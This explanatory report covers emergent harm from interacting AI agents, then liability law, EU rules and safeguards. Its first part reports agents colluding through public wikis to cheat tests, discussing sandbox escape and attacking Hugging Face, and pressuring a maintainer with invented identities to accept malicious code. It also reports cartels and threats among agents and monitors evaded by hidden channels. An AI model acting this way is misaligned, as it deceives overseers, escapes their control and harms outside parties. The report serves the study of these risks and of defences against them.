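Other agents besides the July ones also found one another. In September 2026 Reuters reported that AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German website for programmers that anyone can edit. Independent researchers had discovered the edits in late August. Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that the agents seem to have been working on a test of web research, and that they used the wiki to exchange answers. Unlike the strange phrases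 in *Emergence World*, which stayed inside a simulation, these messages were on a public website that belonged to somebody else.

The agents posted under 3,700 different names that they had given themselves, according to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*. The number of agents may differ, since one agent can use several names and several agents can share one.

OpenAI has acknowledged the activity on the German wiki and says it was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack. The evidence for other websites is weaker. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports that a group of volunteers searched for unusual names and phrases from the German messages and found probable traces of agents on at least 14 sites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Most of the finds are just a few posts, many have no independent confirmation,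 and most have no known link to a particular company.

Anderson reports that, in security tests run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs. They also used accounts that other agents had created. In the same tests, the model pressed the volunteer maintainer of a piece of free software to accept malicious code.

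This makes it less likely that the problem comes from one company's methods alone. But Anderson considers the contact between Mythos agents less serious than OpenAI's case, and his account doesn't show that the contact contributed to the attempted attack. He thinks Anthropic probably also trains its models as subagents, but this is unconfirmed.

### Four lessons and their doubts

Anderson draws four lessons from these incidents and from a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. In that campaign, a hacking group divided the work among several Claude agents so that each part looked harmless.

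Anderson's best-supported lesson is that a group can be unsafe even when its members are safe. The spying campaign supports this well, although people planned the harm, so it wasn't emergent. The July attack is weaker support because its members were already trying to cheat. Anderson acknowledges this and adds that their intent to cheat may also explain why nobody has found an agent that tried to stop the others.

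Anderson also warns that copies of a model can go wrong at the same time, much as central banks fear that similar trading agents will. A situation such as an impossible test with a tempting shortcut could trigger bad behaviour in all of them. He therefore recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from a different family. The use of GPT-5.6 Sol to investigate its own copies illustrates the weakness he describes. However, he cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues that found the spread of bad ideas between agents easy to limit for now, though he suspects that realistic spread may be difficult to reproduce in an experiment.

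More speculatively, he expects groups of rogue agents to develop more ambitious goals than single agents. An agent with a large goal needs more help, so it has more reason to recruit others, and a group that survives attempts to remove it will tend to be persistent. Clark similarly worries that private channels could make it easier for agents to develop harmful goals of their own.

The July case gives this idea little support. The agents sought help when they were stuck, but they remained focused on passing a test. Anderson treats the return of the message board as an example of persistence and says that OpenAI had erased the first one without detecting it, but OpenAI's report shows that some staff had noticed it. New agents built the second board after the company put them in much the same conditions, so the first one didn't survive in any ordinary sense.

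Anderson also warns that fixing one failure can cause another. Agents trained to cooperate may defer too readily to a group, while agents trained to compete may lie or sabotage one another. In a simulated business contest, Claude models formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals. Anthropic blamed training meant to teach business skills and resistance to hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left that training out of Opus 4.8. This is unusually direct evidence that training affects how agents treat one another. It doesn't show how to make an agent that resists a bad group and still works well in a good one, and Anderson says researchers are far from knowing how to balance the two.

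## Responsibility and safeguards for harm with no single author, 2010–2026

OpenAI ran all the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so it was clear who owned them. Responsibility is much harder to settle if the machines belong to several owners and each machine works as intended.

### People, not robots

One answer is that people are always responsible for what robots do. In September 2010, a British group from technology, industry, the arts, law and the social sciences drew up five principles of robotics at a meeting run by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and another public research funder. Winfield gives the draft in *The Ethical Roboticist*. Its second principle is that "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents", and its fifth is that it should be clear who is legally responsible for a robot.

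Bryson (2016) writes in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* that the principles' whole purpose is to make technology serve human wellbeing. Blaming a robot wouldn't serve human wellbeing, because a robot has no money to compensate anyone and its maker would escape responsibility.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias had described a problem with this approach in 2004. His argument runs roughly as follows:

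1. We can fairly hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does.
2. A machine that keeps learning changes its own behaviour, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict it.
3. Neither of them is then fully responsible for what it does, and the machine can't be responsible either.

Matthias called the result a responsibility gap and thought society would have to accept it or give up such machines. Boddington (2016), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, also points out that using robots replaces responsible agents with machines that aren't responsible. For example, you can ask a human courier who is blocking a doorway to move, and blame them if they refuse.

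Interaction between machines widens the responsibility gap, even if the machines don't learn. Two booksellers' pricing programs on Amazon followed one-line rules, yet they pushed the price of a book past $23 million before anyone stepped in. When several owners' machines interact, each owner controls only part of what happens, and an investigator who examines the machines one by one finds nothing wrong. The records are also split between companies, which may use different formats and have good reasons not to share them.

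Owners arguably don't need to predict the exact outcome to be responsible for it. Anyone who puts a machine on a public street or in a market can expect it to meet other machines, and some of those encounters to go badly. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reasoned similarly in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Workers had left a manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it, and a boy was severely burned when one of the lamps fell in and caused an explosion. The judges held the workers' employer liable because burns were a foreseeable danger of the lamps, even though the explosion was not.

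This reply is a convincing argument for precautions and compensation, and it supports a duty to test a machine alongside other machines, keep records and carry insurance. It is less convincing as an argument for blame, because if a vague expectation of trouble were enough, every driver would share the blame for every traffic jam.

### Three delivery robots and an ambulance

An invented case shows where the law has trouble. Three firms each build and run delivery robots in the same city. An ambulance with its siren on turns into a narrow street where there is one robot from each firm:

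1. Firm A's robot stops when it detects a siren, so that drivers can steer round it. It happens to stop in front of the only dropped kerb.
2. Firm B's robot tries to leave the road at the nearest dropped kerb. A's robot is in the way, so B's waits beside it, in the middle of the road.
3. Firm C's robot never comes within a metre of another machine. There isn't enough room to pass B's robot, so it stops on the other side of the road.

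The ambulance can squeeze past any two of the robots but not all three. Passers-by take seven minutes to drag the robots away, and the patient suffers brain damage that earlier treatment would have prevented. This harm is emergent because every robot follows its rules and none would block the street alone.

Suppose that the patient sues. The law varies between countries, but the main difficulties are similar.

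To win a negligence claim, the patient has to show that a firm failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. Each firm can defend its own rule, since stopping for sirens, clearing the road and keeping a distance are all sensible. The patient's best argument is that a careful firm would have tested its robot alongside other robots, or given remote staff a quick way to move it. A court might reject this argument after the first such jam, but the argument would be much stronger after a second.

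Courts usually decide causation by asking whether the injury would have happened anyway. Here, removing any one robot would have let the ambulance through. But if the street had been so narrow that any two of the stopped robots blocked it, each firm could say that removing its robot would have made no difference. Courts make exceptions so that defendants can't all escape liability this way, but these exceptions generally apply only to defendants who did something wrong.

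Under product liability, the patient has to show that a robot was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. Each robot looks safe when an expert examines it alone, so it is defective only if people are entitled to expect a delivery robot to cope with other firms' robots. A court would have few earlier cases to help it decide this.

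Joint liability helps a patient when several firms are liable for the same injury, because the patient doesn't have to work out how much each firm contributed. If firms A, B and C are liable and a court sets damages at €900,000, the patient can collect the full amount from A, which then has to recover the other firms' shares. With equal shares, A ends up paying €300,000, or €450,000 if C is bankrupt and A and B split its share. But joint liability doesn't help if no firm was negligent and no robot was defective, because then no firm is liable.

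Another solution is to make operators pay without proof of fault or defect. Germany already does this for most injuries that motor vehicles cause on the road. A similar rule for delivery robots, with compulsory insurance, would probably compensate the patient. It could be unfair to a firm whose robot merely happened to be there, but the firm, unlike the patient, can spread the cost over thousands of deliveries.

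### European law in late 2026

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) should make the patient's claim easier. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It covers only products that reach the market or enter service after that date, so robots already on the streets will stay under the old rules.

The directive treats software as a product. Under Article 7, a court that has to decide whether a product is defective must consider, among other things:

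- how any ability to keep learning or gain new features after sale affects the product
- the foreseeable effects on it of other products that people are likely to use together with it, including connected ones.

The rule on learning closes part of Matthias's gap. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer whose design allows a product to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. Firm B therefore couldn't avoid liability by arguing that its robot had taught itself to wait in the road.

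It is less clear whether the rule on other products would apply to the blocked street. The preamble's example is a smart home, where somebody chooses to connect the devices, whereas nobody chose to use the three robots together. A court could still decide that their makers should have expected them to meet. The rule also concerns what other products do to the product in question, so it fits B's robot, which couldn't reach the kerb, better than A's, which was in the way.

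Evidence should be easier to get because courts can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant records. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, courts must presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely, unless the manufacturer disproves it. Manufacturers can generally also defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence becomes weaker as more studies of interacting machines are published.

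The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not purely financial losses. Customers who overpay because of pricing programs would have to rely on competition law. The European Commission had also proposed a directive to help victims of AI prove negligence, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

The EU's AI Act is mainly about prevention. For a "high-risk" system, the provider's technical documentation must describe how the system interacts with other AI systems, where applicable. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from its interaction with people or other systems. After release, the provider must analyse the system's interaction with other AI systems where relevant.

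The EU's rules for high-risk AI don't require rival providers to test their systems together, keep a joint log or agree on who can stop the whole group. Even if delivery robots counted as high-risk, three providers could each assess their own robots carefully and all miss that the robots might block a street together. The rules also don't apply yet, because in July 2026 the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

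### Wrongdoing that nobody planned

Emergent harm is even harder to deal with in criminal law, since most serious crimes require intent. Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, argues that criminologists should study AI agents as participants in society as well as tools, without assuming that they have minds. He calls behaviour deviant if it departs from what people expect, unlawful if it breaks a legal rule and criminal if it breaks the criminal law. He also distinguishes two ways in which groups of agents can do wrong:

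| | Agents built to do wrong | Wrongdoing that emerges unplanned |
|---|---|---|
| Source | People give the agents an illegal goal | Agents with legitimate goals adapt to one another |
| Example | One agent finds vulnerable people on social media, others win their trust and steal their login details, and another empties their accounts | Investment assistants discover a loophole and start to deceive their clients |
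| Responsibility | Lies with the people who set the agents up | Spread among many people, or unclear |

The distinction affects where investigators start. If people built the agents to steal, the police can look for those people, but if the wrongdoing was unplanned, they have to reconstruct how the agents affected one another. Campedelli compares a group of such agents to a black box with two layers, because outsiders can't easily see what happens inside each agent or between them.

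His evidence for unplanned wrongdoing is weaker than he suggests. He says that algorithms at German petrol stations learned to collude and so broke the law without human intent. The study of those stations did not establish that the algorithms colluded or that the law was broken.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face don't fit neatly into either category, because nobody built them to break in, but they were already looking for a way to cheat. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, studied 18 incidents from 2026, including that attack, and call the agents deviant but not criminal. Drawing on the sociologist Robert Merton, they explain that the agents had a goal, found the permitted route blocked and took another. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Some invented identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious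 code, but the volunteer refused, which prevented any harm.

Lemieux and Abouzeid separate responsibility for prevention from blame and legal liability. The distinction is especially useful for emergent harm, where somebody can have the job of preventing a jam without being at fault when one happens. They borrow three roles from crime prevention: handlers control a possible offender, guardians protect a possible target, and place managers control the setting. In the invented street, the three firms are the handlers, and the city council would be the place manager, the only party that could make all three follow one rule about sirens.

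Their incidents came to light through disclosure, so they can't show how often agents behave this way, as the two researchers acknowledge.

### Three tiers of control

Australia's industry department commissioned a study of what organisations can do about interacting agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, published the results in August. The study doesn't commit the government to any policy. It sorts groups of language-model agents into three tiers, according to the minimum set of rules that binds any two of them:

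| Tier | Example | Who can fix a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Singular: one organisation governs every agent | A company's internal assistants | That organisation |
| Federated: several organisations accept common rules | Sellers' pricing agents in an online marketplace | Each organisation for its own agents, and the marketplace for what passes between them |
| Open: no common authority | Agents that deal with strangers on the internet | Each organisation for its own agents, and voluntary groups for the rest |

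A system's tier depends on where its owner uses it, and the tier can change without the owner noticing. For example, a company may still think it controls its whole customer service system after customers have started sending their own agents to use it.

The tiers also apply to the delivery robots. Without common rules, the robots are in an open environment. A city could move them into the federated tier by licensing only those that follow a shared siren rule.

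Shared rules have to be precise. Reid and colleagues describe an order form that gives the delivery date as 03-07-2026 and the quantity as 18. Both agents use the form correctly, but the buyer's agent means 18 bags of coffee on 7 March and the supplier's agent understands 18 crates on 3 July.

The researchers also explain why investigators may not be able to identify which agent caused a failure. The records may be incomplete, or the decisive step may be hard to spot, and better record-keeping helps with both. But sometimes there is no decisive step, because many reasonable actions together caused the harm. They therefore suggest making particular people accountable before anything goes wrong, which extends the fifth EPSRC principle to the whole system.

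Much of the study's discussion of open environments explores what could happen, without claiming to predict it. Nobody has yet seen agents reshape or take over their shared infrastructure on a large scale, and the organisations the researchers consulted rarely connected agents to one another on purpose. The study is more useful as a list of controls than as a guide to choosing between them, because it seldom reports measurements of how well they work.

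### Which loop each safeguard breaks

Safeguards interrupt interaction at different points, so one that prevents a market crash may do nothing for an ambulance.

| Safeguard | What it interrupts | Effect on the blocked street |
|---|---|---|
| Testing agents in groups | Harmful reactions, before release | Could reveal the jam |
| Identities and joint logs | Nothing directly, but they help people trace a reaction | Would help the patient's claim |
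| Limits on speed | Fast feedback and actions that arrive at once | Little |
| Varied models | Copies making the same mistake | None, since the robots already differ |
| Monitored shared channels | Hidden coordination and the spread of bad methods | Little, unless the robots exchange messages |
| A power to halt the group | A loop that is already running | Harmful, unless the robots clear the road first |

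Good evidence shows that group tests find failures. For instance, Anthropic's agents often chose wrongly as a group, while one agent with the same facts almost always chose correctly. We have much less evidence on how many failures these tests prevent after release. The results also go out of date quickly. If each of the three robot firms updates its software once a month, the city gets 36 new combinations a year. A firm that can't get its rivals' software can test against a substitute, such as copies of its own agent, but copies would all follow the same siren rule and might never block one another.

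Identities matter because a crowd of agents may belong to very few people. According to Reid and colleagues, security researchers found that more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook had only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. One owner could therefore easily make an agent look trustworthy by having dozens of others recommend it. However, no widely trusted organisation issues identities to agents yet. A joint log has limits too, since a firm's signature shows it stands by its record but doesn't prove the record is true.

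Limits on speed have the best record outside the laboratory. Random delays keep machines from acting at the same moment, and circuit breakers have interrupted sudden market falls. These limits work when a short wait gives something else, such as a buyer or a power station, time to respond. They may not help with slower systems, since pricing programs that act only once a day could still keep prices high. A cap on requests would probably have helped Anthropic's agents, which asked 2.4 million times for a few places in a queue, but this has not been tested.

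Using varied models is less reliable than it sounds. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models by Kim and others. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. On a question with four options, three of them wrong, random errors would match only a third of the time.

Groups of AI agents from different companies can also spread a mistake. In 2025, one such group worked together in a public experiment called AI Village. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, and a Claude agent created an empty file with a matching name. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them that it didn't exist.

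Variety can even cause harm. The three delivery robots blocked the street because their rules differed. Using different models makes sense when machines check one another's work, but machines that have to get out of one another's way need a shared rule.

Monitoring a shared channel helps only if somebody can understand the messages and act in time. DeepMind's agents sent complaints to an address that nobody watched, and OpenAI's staff saw a message board in June but let the test continue. Monitoring can also backfire if developers train agents to satisfy the monitor. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite experiments in which penalising a model's visible reasoning made it harder to monitor.

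Agents that coordinate only through prices leave no messages to read. Reid and colleagues suggest that marketplaces look for prices that rise together and automatically suspend the sellers' agents. This could punish honest sellers, whose prices also rise together when their costs go up.

Halting a whole group of agents is most practical when one company runs them all. An agent that creates other agents should pass any shutdown order on to them, because they may otherwise keep running after it stops. Time limits can stop any that miss the order. A stock exchange can also halt all trading on it, because every trade passes through its computers. Nobody has that kind of control over the open internet. Reid and colleagues report that no standards body has brought operators together to arrange a common halt, and that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have after stopping other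 people's agents.

Stopping all the machines isn't always safe. When Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, they stranded passengers in moving traffic. In the invented street, an order to halt would have kept the ambulance waiting. Somebody with authority over all three firms needed to order the robots to clear the road and give them a place to go.
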